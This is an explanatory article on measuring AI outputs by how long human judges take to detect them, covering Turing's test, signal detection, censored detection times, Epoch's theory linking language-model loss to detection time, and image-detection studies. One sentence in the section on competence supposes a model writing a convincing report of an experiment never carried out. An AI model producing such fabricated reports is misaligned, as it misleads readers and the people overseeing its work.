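# Human time, effort and expertise as a measure of AI outputs

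## What is measured when people are timed at judging AI outputs

Most tests of AI systems compare outputs with known answers. Others measure how much time or effort a person needs to tell that an output is artificial or wrong. They might record the milliseconds someone takes to recognise a generated face, the minutes of conversation before someone identifies a chatbot, or the hours a programmer works before finding the bug in generated code. Alan Turing described a test of this kind in 1950, and psychologists had timed people's judgements long before that. These measurements also matter in practice, because people who supervise AI systems have to check what the systems produce, and the time and effort needed to detect problems determine how much work that is.

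### Two tasks and three costs

Judges in these studies have one of two tasks. In an origin judgement, they decide whether a human or an AI system produced something. In flaw detection, they decide whether an output is wrong or defective, whoever made it. The two tasks can give opposite results, though they are easy to confuse because bad work often used to reveal that a machine had produced it. In a sample exchange in Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an unseen player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about half a minute and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A judge who checks the arithmetic finds the error in seconds, but to a judge deciding whether the player is human, a slow answer with a slip in the hundreds column looks very much like a person's. Conversely, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*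 that a program can play excellent Go and still be easy to tell from a human player.

Judging AI outputs takes time, effort and expertise. Time is the simplest to record, either with a clock or as an amount of material, such as words read or moves watched. Effort is what the judge does in that time. An hour spent re-deriving every line of a proof takes more effort than an hour spent skimming one. Expertise is the knowledge and skill the judge already has. These can substitute for one another (a specialist may spot in two minutes what a layperson would miss in a day), so a figure in minutes means little without knowing who the judges were and how they worked. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for generated images, admitted only judges who had first sorted at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes correctly in a trial of 100. Its results therefore describe screened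 judges, who are probably better than the general public at telling real images from fakes.

*A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) defines a system as undetectable only relative to a stated context. The context includes the kind of content, the humans whose work serves as the comparison, the share of machine-made items, the weight given to each kind of mistake, and the classifiers (the procedures that sort the items) and the features they use. Changing any of these can change the verdict. For example, a generator's output might be undetectable among impressionist paintings in general but detectable among Monet's.

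### Fixing the time or fixing the accuracy

Turing's test, which he called the imitation game, relies on an origin judgement. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen players, at first a man and a woman, and has to say which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He offered this as a conjecture about progress and did not propose it as a pass mark.

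The prediction follows one of the two basic designs in this field, in which the experimenter sets a time limit, here five minutes, and measures the judge's accuracy. In the other design, the experimenter sets an accuracy in advance and measures the discrimination time, which is how much time or material the judge needs to reach that accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues built a timed and an untimed test of whether people can tell generated images from real ones. In the timed test, an image flashes up, a series of distorted images follows to wipe out any after-image, and the judge answers "real" or "fake". Exposures start at 500 milliseconds. Right answers shorten the next exposure and wrong answers lengthen it, which is meant to settle on the exposure at which the judge is right about 75% of the time. A score of 500 milliseconds means that people can tell the system's images from real ones only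 at exposures of 500 milliseconds or longer. The untimed test lets judges look for as long as they like at 50 real and 50 generated images and reports the percentage they get wrong, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The timed test takes an hour per judge, compared with ten minutes for the untimed one.

Evaluators like discrimination time partly because people can understand half a second or twenty minutes without statistical training. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* converts a language model's prediction error, an abstract number, into the average amount of text a judge would need to tell the model from a human. Barnett's plainer account of the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, presents that conversion as its main purpose. The reasoning is that a judge could exploit any defect in a system's competence, so output that nobody can tell from an expert's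 must be about as good. But quick detection does not prove incompetence, as the Go program shows.

The other advantage of discrimination time is headroom, because it can still separate chatbots when judges do no better than chance within a fixed time limit. Two chatbots that fool everyone for one minute get the same score on a one-minute test, even if judges would catch one after five minutes and the other only after an hour. This is why some researchers score chatbots by how long they can converse before judges detect them. Barnett and Besiroglu project that the text a judge needs will grow with the computation spent on training, from the length of a tweet to the length of a book. They base this projection on theory and assumed values for human skill, not on timing readers. Headroom also depends on judges becoming more accurate with extra time. If a judge's accuracy levels off at 70%, that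 judge has no 75% discrimination time.

### Why a longer time is ambiguous

Many studies don't strictly follow either design. They let judges work at their own pace and record how long each one took, so both time and accuracy can vary. This is a problem because people can trade accuracy for speed, which is among the oldest findings of experimental psychology. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this finding for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right.

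The usual explanation is that a judge gathers evidence piece by piece and answers once the total for one side reaches a threshold. Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently worked out the statistics of this procedure, known as sequential sampling. For example, an inspector deciding whether to reject a batch of goods can examine units one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough, which saves a lot of work compared with always examining the same number. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more accurate, because chance fluctuations have more time to cancel out. The judge chooses the threshold, often without knowing it, and the choice isn't recorded when only the time is measured.

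Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy*, therefore warn against reading either speed or accuracy directly as a person's ability. They use the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical form of the threshold account. Its drift rate *v* is the speed at which evidence builds up, and depends on the judge's perceptiveness and the strength of the clues. Its boundary separation *a* is the distance between the thresholds for the two answers, and represents the judge's caution. In the simplest form of the model, with no initial leaning and the noise set to 1, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*va*)), and the mean time to decide is (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2). Accuracy and speed therefore both depend on caution as well as on drift rate, as a few values show.

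| Case | *v* | *a* | Accuracy | Mean time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Harder item | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |
| More careful judge | 1 | 2.27 | 91% | 0.92 |
| Judge with no usable clue | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |

Halving the strength of the evidence lengthens the decision by about a fifth and lowers accuracy. A modest rise in caution lengthens it by about the same amount but raises accuracy, so someone with only the times could not tell the two cases apart. The stuck judge in the last row takes longest of all, learns nothing, and finally answers on noise alone. Even if someone correctly infers from the time that an output was hard to judge, the reason remains unclear, because a long search for flaws may mean that the output has few or that they are hard to find.

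The equations come from quick choices, typically of around a second, so we shouldn't expect them to predict how long a reader takes over a legal brief. The ambiguity doesn't depend on the equations, though. If anything, it gets worse with longer tasks, where judges can also change method halfway or take a break.

One remedy is for experimenters to set the threshold themselves. They can impose several deadlines and plot accuracy against time, or move the deadline until the judge reaches a target accuracy. Rinkenauer and colleagues, in an experiment that Heitz describes, aimed for 97.5%, 82% and 66% correct by shifting deadlines in steps of 30 milliseconds. The full curve can show differences that a single deadline would miss. Heitz and Engle gave people with high and low working-memory capacity a letter-identification task under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the hard items, both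 groups guessed at the shortest deadlines and eventually reached about the same accuracy, but they improved at different rates in between. A test with only one very short or very generous limit would have found no difference.

### Sensitivity and leaning

Accuracy is also ambiguous because it reflects a judge's bias as well as skill. Some judges call an item AI-made at the slightest doubt, and others hardly ever do. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard way to separate bias from skill. A hit is an AI-made item that the judge calls "AI", and a false alarm is a human-made item that the judge calls "AI". The judge says "AI" when the impression an item makes passes a cut-off called the criterion. Moving the criterion raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. To have more hits and fewer false alarms at once, a judge must see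 a bigger difference between AI-made and human-made items.

Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", measures how well a judge tells the two classes apart. It is the distance between the judge's average impressions of the two classes, in standard deviations, and is calculated as d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has positions of 0.52 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.0. A more suspicious judge with 90% hits and 60% false alarms has positions of 1.28 and 0.25, so d′ is also about 1.0. On a set of 100 AI-made and 100 human-made items, the first judge gets 140 right (70%) and the second 130 (65%), even though they are about equally able to tell the classes apart.

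In flaw detection, a judge's leaning can matter more than the score. If "yes" now means "this is wrong", the judge with 70% hits approves 30% of the faulty outputs, which is that judge's false acceptance rate. The suspicious judge approves only 10% of them but also rejects 60% of the sound ones. The better judge for a hospital or a software company depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do there. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion drifts, not because their perception dulls, and that diagnosis has led to remedies that would fail if dulled perception were the cause.

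In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) had judges read conversations involving people and early language models. The judges correctly identified the humans 66% of the time and the AI systems 47% of the time, an average of 57%. If "AI" is the yes answer, the hit rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 34%. This gives a d′ of only about 0.34, where zero would mean the judges could not tell humans from AI. The judges also leaned clearly towards answering "human".

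The measure d′ is independent of the judge's leaning toward one answer only if the impressions within each class follow a normal curve and both curves have the same spread. Experimenters can't check these assumptions with yes-or-no answers alone. They need graded ratings, such as how sure the judge is. d′ also depends on viewing time, so a reported d′ is incomplete without it.

### When the judge never notices

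Some judges detect nothing before the study ends. Their detection times are censored, which means the experimenter knows only that each time, if there is one, is longer than the study. Suppose nine judges each get an hour to look for the same planted flaw, an error the experimenter has put into a report on purpose. Five find it, after 10, 20, 25, 35 and 50 minutes, and four are still searching when the hour is up. If the experimenter drops those four, the median detection time is 25 minutes. The median for all nine is 50 minutes, whatever the four missing times would have been. Entering the four as 60 minutes each makes the average too low, because every one of them would have taken longer than that.

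Dropping the undetected cases makes a system look easier to detect than it is, and the error tends to be largest for the most convincing systems, which have the most undetected cases. Medical statisticians face the same problem with survival times. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients with a true median time of 25 and about 31% of cases censored on average. Discarding the censored cases gave an estimated median of 22.06, while the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard correction, gave 25.09.

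The Kaplan–Meier method counts each case for exactly as long as it was observed. For judges, it estimates the share still searching after each detection by multiplying the previous share by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of judges still searching just before that moment and *d* is the number who detect something at it. A judge whose session ends at 30 minutes counts in *n* until then and afterwards drops out. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) stress in *Survival Analysis Part I* that leaving must carry no information about what would have happened next. A judge called away by a fire alarm meets this condition, but one who gives up because the flaw seems impossible to find does not, and if many judges leave for that reason, the corrected estimate of detection time will still be too short.

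Very short times can also go unmeasured. Zhou and colleagues could not show images for less than 100 milliseconds, and for two weak image generators the judges quickly reached that minimum and stayed there. The true thresholds may have been anywhere below it, so the two generators tied on timed scores, but their untimed error rates differed.

In flaw detection, a wrong approval is what statisticians call a competing event, because it rules out a later detection. A judge who approves a faulty report after ten minutes has stopped looking, just as a patient who dies can no longer relapse. In one set of transplant data that Alligon and colleagues cite, treating deaths as ordinary censoring gave a five-year probability of relapse of 0.515, while the correct analysis gave 0.316. An evaluator who records wrong approvals as "not yet detected" makes the same mistake and will overestimate how many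 flaws the judges would have caught.

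## The statistical theory of how much text a judge needs

Using enough judges for long enough to avoid these problems is expensive. Barnett and Besiroglu's method, which their research group Epoch calls the direct approach, replaces the judges with a calculation. The calculation uses the prediction error that developers already record while training a language model.

### From prediction error to evidence

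A language model first learns by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Researchers call its average prediction error cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats, so a probability of 90% gives 0.11 and one of 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these errors over all the tokens.

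Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people don't always continue a sentence in the same way. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore split the loss in two:

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*)

Here *p* stands for the probabilities with which people produce each token, and *q* for the model's. The entropy, H(*p*), is the irreducible loss and reflects how unpredictable people are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(*p*‖*q*), is the reducible loss and comes from errors in the model's probabilities.

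The KL divergence also measures how much evidence a judge gets, on average, from each word a person writes. Suppose a person writes only "yes" and "no", each half the time, and a model writes "yes" 75% of the time. The model's loss on the person's words is 0.837 nats per word, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.144 is KL divergence. A judge who knows these frequencies reads words from an unknown source. The person is twice as likely as the model to write "no", so each "no" doubles the odds in the person's favour, while each "yes" cuts them by a third. In logarithms, a "no" adds 0.693 and a "yes" takes away 0.405. If the person is writing, both words come equally often, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.144 per word, which is the KL divergence.

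### Counting the tokens

The judge in this theory follows Wald's sequential procedure, starting at even odds, updating them with every token and stopping once they reach a chosen level in either direction. The log-odds go up and down along the way, but they drift by the KL divergence per token, so the average number of tokens is roughly the required log-odds divided by that drift. For a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, writes this as

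*T* ≈ ln 10 / (*L* − *L*∞)

where *L* is the model's loss and *L*∞ the irreducible loss. Liu puts the reducible loss of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 0.14 nats per token. An ideal judge would then need 2.30 / 0.14, or about 16 tokens, which is a short sentence. Halving the reducible loss doubles the figure to 33. The formula runs slightly high, because a judge who stops at 10 to 1 picks the wrong side about once in eleven times and reaches that mistake early. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller version allows for this and gives 13 or 14 tokens here, or about 32 for a judge who wants 99% confidence.

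The figure of 0.14 is a prediction from a scaling law, an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the losses of many models of different sizes. Loss falls towards a fixed minimum as developers add parameters and training data. Liu's version expresses the reducible loss, the part above that minimum, as 1070 / *C*^0.154, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Under this law, a hundred times more training computation roughly doubles the text a judge needs.

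Barnett and Besiroglu call the average number of samples a judge needs the model's k-performance. A sample can be a token, a picture or a move in a game. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster, which means a grandmaster has to watch 250 moves on average to tell its play reliably from another grandmaster's. Nearly all chess games are shorter than that, so the program would be very hard to identify from any one game, and Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it plays about as well as a grandmaster or better. The computation needed to train it is then an upper limit on what grandmaster-level chess requires, since a method that doesn't imitate anyone might need less.

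### The slowdown factor

No human judge knows that a person is exactly 1.7 times as likely as a model to begin a paragraph with "However". Barnett and Besiroglu model this shortfall by dividing the judge's updates by a constant, the slowdown factor:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / slowdown

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely one source is to produce the text than the other. If the reducible loss is 0.14, a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 needs about 165 tokens, and one with a factor of 53 needs about 870.

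Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast of transformative AI, which builds on this theory, needs two values that nobody had measured: the slowdown factor and the k-performance at which a language model would be good enough to transform the economy. They asked Epoch staff for estimates and averaged the answers. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown factor, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the required k-performance.

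These ranges make the forecast very uncertain. With the middle values, a slowdown factor of 53 and about 21,000 tokens, Liu's formula and scaling law require close to a billion times GPT-4's training computation. With the highest slowdown factor and the lowest k-performance, GPT-4 had already met the target. The opposite combination requires about 10^19 times as much computation as GPT-4. Worse judges make the target easier to reach because they take longer to detect the same model.

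Liu's own forecast uses a slowdown factor of 10 and a scientific paper of 4,000 words. In this forecast, a judge would need about 150 words to tell GPT-4's writing from a human's. Raising that to 4,000 words, about 27 times as many, would take two billion times the computation and cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be just a larger version of GPT-4.

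### Underweighting evidence and missing it

Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who weighs evidence correctly but notices only a fraction of it, such as someone who searches a generated picture for artefacts and overlooks a telltale pixel. They treat this as equivalent to the slowdown factor, since a judge who notices a tenth of the clues gathers evidence, on average, as slowly as one who gives every clue a tenth of its proper weight.

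The equivalence holds only for average speed. A judge who underweights everything tenfold and stops on feeling 10 to 1 sure has by then seen evidence that supports odds of 10^10 to 1. This judge claims to be about 91% sure but is almost never wrong, which is extreme underconfidence. A judge who misses nine tokens in ten but uses the rest correctly, and stops at the same felt odds, is right about 91% of the time, as claimed.

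A time limit makes the two even easier to tell apart. Underweighting shrinks the log-odds but doesn't change which side they favour, so an underweighting judge who has to answer early gives the same answer as an ideal judge. A judge who misses evidence knows less, and so makes more mistakes. The table compares them for a reducible loss of 0.14, assuming the evidence is normally distributed.

| Judge | Average tokens to feel 10 to 1 sure | Right at that point | Right if stopped after 40 tokens |
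|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | about 16 | 91% | 95% |
| Gives all evidence a tenth of its weight | about 165 | almost 100% | 95% |
| Misses nine tokens in ten | about 165 | 91% | 70% |

Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) raises another difficulty with underweighting. Judges could notice that they update too slowly, estimate their slowdown factor and correct for it. Sempere suspects that people also misread evidence, taking some of it to favour one source when it favours the other. If a judge misreads 45% of the clues this way, the log-odds drift at a tenth of the ideal speed but fluctuate as much as before, so they soon reach a decision boundary by chance. This judge would answer after about 19 tokens on average and be right only 56% of the time, so looking for a longer discrimination time would not reveal the misreading.

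### Attempts to measure the factor

Liu estimated the slowdown factor from two-minute chats in the online game *Human or Not?*, whose players guessed whether they had talked to a person or a bot. By Liu's count, each side sent 30 to 50 tokens, and the players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Liu converted these percentages into odds of 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, took logarithms and divided by the number of tokens, which gave 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would have gathered 0.14 nats per token, so Liu's estimate of the slowdown factor is 5 to 14.

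This estimate is fragile. Without the rounding, it widens to between 5 and 17. The 0.14 applies only to GPT-4, but the game also used models whose developers had published neither their training computation nor their loss. The theory also assumes a judge who only reads, while the game's players could ask questions.

Converting accuracy into evidence is a bigger problem. If impressions are normally distributed, the evidence a judge has gathered by a fixed stopping point is d′²/2, which is 0.13 nats at 60% correct and 0.55 nats at 70%. Liu uses 0.41 and 0.85. With the lower values, the slowdown factor is between about 8 and 55, and the top of that range is close to the middle of the Epoch staff's estimates. Even this range makes sense only if the players missed or misread evidence, because if they had merely underweighted it, they should have been right more than 90% of the time.

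Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a more direct experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for answering quickly and for stating confidence that matched their accuracy. Comparing the average number of words they needed with the ideal judge's average would give the slowdown factor. Repeating the test with other models and kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant, as the theory requires. Volunteers rewarded for accurate confidence would also learn to stop underweighting evidence, so most of the remaining slowdown would come from clues they missed.

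Barnett and Besiroglu reported no results from this experiment and described their whole method as untested. A year later, Liu still called the slowdown factor unknown. Liu also pointed out that calculating what an ideal judge would do requires knowing how likely a person is to write a given phrase, but many possible phrases appear in no collection of text. Liu suggested using language models for both sources, perhaps the same model at two temperatures (a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words). The experimenter would then know every probability exactly. However, this experiment would measure how well people tell two machines apart, and the slowdown factor for telling a machine from a person might differ.

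### When the average is misleading

In real text, unlike in the yes-or-no example, each token depends on those before it, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic. Roughly, this means that its statistical patterns stay the same throughout and that one very long text is representative of all texts. A theorem then guarantees that the average evidence per token settles to a single value as the text gets longer. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language doesn't fully meet this assumption, because a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. The guarantee also concerns very long texts, but an ideal judge would often stop after a sentence.

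Sempere found the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but wanted more discussion of where this assumption fails, and wondered whether texts containing new scientific discoveries might be an example. It can also fail in more ordinary cases, such as when a model is much better at imitating legal notices than jokes. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.27 nats per token on half the documents and 0.01 on the other half. The average is 0.14, so the formula gives 16 tokens. But an ideal judge would need about 9 tokens for the first kind and 230 for the second, an average of roughly 120.

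Rare but obvious giveaways cause a different error. The theory assumes that judges stop with odds only just past their threshold. Sempere objects that this would be false for a model whose output is nearly always convincing but occasionally contains an unmistakable flaw, like the malformed hands in some generated pictures. For example, if a model writes exactly as people do except that 5% of its pages contain a phrase no person would use, its reducible loss is only 0.05 nats per page, so the formula gives 45 pages. But the first such phrase appears after 20 pages on average, and a judge who had been leaning towards "human" is then immediately certain that the text came from the model.

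This happens because developers measure loss on text that people wrote, while k-performance concerns text that the model wrote. The evidence per token can differ between the two. Liu notes this, but treats the two quantities as about equal when the model is close to human. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to something people do write. A single Z would prove that a text was human, but in the model's own text a judge could only notice that no Z had appeared. Noticing this would take thousands of letters, because Z makes up less than 0.1% of English text.

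### Models trained to do more than imitate

The theory describes a model that has only been pretrained to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for qualities such as solving a problem or helping a user. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later training. A chatbot may be easier to detect than we would expect from its underlying model's loss if it has a polite and recognisable house style, or harder if its developers have trained or instructed it to pass as a person.

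The later training also changes what the model can do. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists the losses of several models and their scores on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.88, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Under its own assumptions, the theory would predict about the same k-performance for GPT-4o and o3.

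Ivanov found the same pattern in 19 openly available reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. The fit controlled for how each model divides text into tokens, and the result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

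### Does passing for human prove competence?

The direct approach assumes that a model is competent if its text can't be distinguished from an expert's. This is necessarily true of a perfect copy, because a model that produces every possible text exactly as often as an expert does also produces correct texts as often.

The guarantee for an imperfect copy is much weaker. Suppose an expert always solves a certain problem, and an ideal judge needs about one whole solution's worth of text to reach 10 to 1. The KL divergence over the solution is about ln 10, and a model with that divergence could still fail nine times in ten. If a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 needed the same amount of text, the divergence would be 53 times larger, and the guaranteed success rate would be practically zero. So with human judges, the premise holds only if they are good at noticing failures in particular. A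 model could also write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody carried out, and readers of the text alone might have no way to know.

The best-known philosophical objection is older and concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had stored every sensible conversation that could fit within a test of fixed length. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but Block argued that it had no intelligence of its own and that its replies reflected only the intelligence of its makers. This objection weakens Turing's test as a criterion of intelligence more than it weakens Barnett and Besiroglu's premise, because the machine's answers are as good as a person's within the time limit, though it has nothing to print once the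 conversation runs past the stored lines.

Stuart Shieber replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the length of the test rules out such a machine in practice. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length, so the table soon becomes too big for any physical object to hold. A machine with a smaller table could pass only if the judge happened to ask questions it had stored answers to, and the chance of that quickly becomes negligible as the test gets longer. Shieber accepted that passing does not logically prove intelligence, but argued that it can be statistical evidence strong enough for any practical purpose.

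By a rough calculation, the test can be short. Most of the estimates of English entropy that Liu collects are near 0.8 bits per character. At that rate, a judge typing 500 characters, or about a hundred words, has around 10^120 sensible things to type, and the table needs an answer to each. That is about as many answers as the number of bits the observable universe could store, by physicists' more generous estimates.

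Shieber's argument depends on judges being able to choose their questions. A machine that copied out an obscure novel could fool a judge for hours if the judge could only read. Measuring loss on new text guards against this, because a machine that had only stored old books would predict the new text badly.

The converse of the premise is false, since experts can identify a superhuman Go program by moves that no person would make. As a Go program improves, its discrimination time may rise as its play approaches human level and then fall once it surpasses that level. A program that experts can identify after 20 moves might therefore be very weak or stronger than any human player.

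### The loss figures of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

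We can interpret a fall in loss without knowing the irreducible part, which reflects how unpredictable people are and is the same for every model on a fixed set of text. The whole drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model must therefore be a drop in KL divergence. This assumes that both models divide the text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenization method with GPT-4o and that its figures may not correct for the change.

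Calculating a detection time requires the KL divergence itself, which in turn requires the irreducible loss. The table shows the detection times that Liu's formula gives for the two models at several possible values of the irreducible loss.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Ideal judge's tokens at a loss of 0.91 | Ideal judge's tokens at a loss of 0.76 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 times |
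| 0.50 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 times |
| 0.65 | 8.9 | 21 | 2.4 times |
| 0.75 | 14 | 230 | 16 times |

The same published figures are therefore compatible with hardly any change in detection time or with a very large one. Pachocki's expectations make the last row unlikely. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, which no model could reach if the minimum were 0.75. All these times apply only to OpenAI's code and to a judge who knows both sets of probabilities. A human judge's time would also depend on the slowdown factor.

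Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve. Oaoage explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Under the theory, a lower loss from Anthropic would therefore not show that its model was harder to distinguish from a programmer.

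Any loss that a model achieves is an upper limit on the irreducible loss, so more loss figures could only lower that limit. Liu explains that there is no general way to calculate a lower limit. Digits from deep inside π look completely random yet follow a simple rule, and nobody can rule out similar undiscovered regularities in text. Estimates for English therefore differ. The scaling law behind Liu's 0.14 implies an irreducible loss of about 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates are near 0.8. The gap is equivalent to about 0.8 nats per token, nearly six times the reducible loss from which Liu calculates how long GPT-4 would last.

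## Experiments that control or record viewing and reading time

Experimenters can measure how much material judges need instead of calculating it. They have done this most precisely with pictures, because a computer can show a picture for an exact fraction of a second. Reading is harder to control, so studies of text usually let judges take as long as they like, as do many studies of voice and video. The time judges take is then a result of the study, and it is much harder to interpret than a time set by the experimenters.

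### A score in milliseconds

The timed version of HYPE, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is still the clearest example of discrimination time used as a score. Exposures start at 500 milliseconds, shorten after right answers and lengthen after wrong ones, staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Perception psychologists call this procedure an adaptive staircase and have used it since at least 1962. Judges in HYPE learn after each answer whether it was right.

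A block has 150 pictures, half of them real. If the procedure works, the exposure ends up hovering around the judge's threshold, so Zhou and colleagues took the exposure that occurred most often in each block (the modal exposure) and averaged it over three blocks per judge and 30 judges per test. They tested several generators of faces, with these results:

| Generator | Picture width | Timed score | Errors with unlimited time |
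|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, typical faces only | 64 pixels | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 64 pixels | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, typical faces only | 1,024 pixels | 363 ms | 27.6% |
| StyleGAN, all faces | 1,024 pixels | 241 ms | 19.0% |
| BEGAN | 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

Testing one generator cost about $360 with the timed version and $60 with the untimed one. Apart from the tie at the bottom, the two versions ranked the generators in the same order, so Zhou and colleagues recommended the untimed version as a cheaper substitute. The untimed version was also more precise. For StyleGAN's large pictures, the 95% confidence intervals of the timed scores were 300 to 424 milliseconds with typical faces and 185 to 303 with all faces, which overlap slightly. The untimed intervals did not overlap. Zhou and colleagues calculated these intervals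 by repeatedly resampling their 30 judges, so the intervals account for chance variation in which judges were drawn from the pool, but not for a change to a different pool.

The timed score also doesn't capture what people find when they keep looking. ProGAN's small faces and StyleGAN's large ones had almost identical thresholds, but with unlimited time judges got 40% wrong in the ProGAN test and 28% in the StyleGAN test. Picture size probably explains the difference, because after the first glance there is little left to find in a face 64 pixels wide and more in a large one.

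The top row of the table is puzzling. With unlimited time, judges called 38% of StyleGAN's small faces fake and 39% of the real ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. An exposure of under a second shouldn't then make people 75% accurate, so a threshold of 439 milliseconds makes no sense. The judges in the timed test may have learned from the feedback on 450 pictures. If they didn't, the threshold mostly reflects where the staircase starts and how it moves when someone is guessing.

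Any good generator would cause this problem today. If people fail at every exposure time, there is no threshold to find, and the staircase either wanders or climbs to its upper limit. Raising the limit would help only if people could see the flaws with more time. HYPE's scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from an older type of generator, whose faults people could often see in a third of a second.

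### Assigning the viewing time at random

A simpler design gives each picture a randomly chosen viewing time and measures accuracy at each time. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) used this design on a public website. Between February and June 2024, 37,568 visitors gave 539,749 answers on 149 photographs and 450 images from the diffusion models Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a visitor's first five images, the website showed each later image for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or without a limit. Because these times were assigned at random, differences in accuracy between the conditions are effects of viewing time, not of harder images or more careful visitors.

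The table's last column gives the sensitivity, d′, calculated from these percentages. Accuracy on photographs levelled off by 5 seconds, so the later rows assume 77%.

| Viewing time | Generated images identified | Photographs identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.2 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.6 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.7 |
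| No limit | 82% | about 77% | 1.7 |

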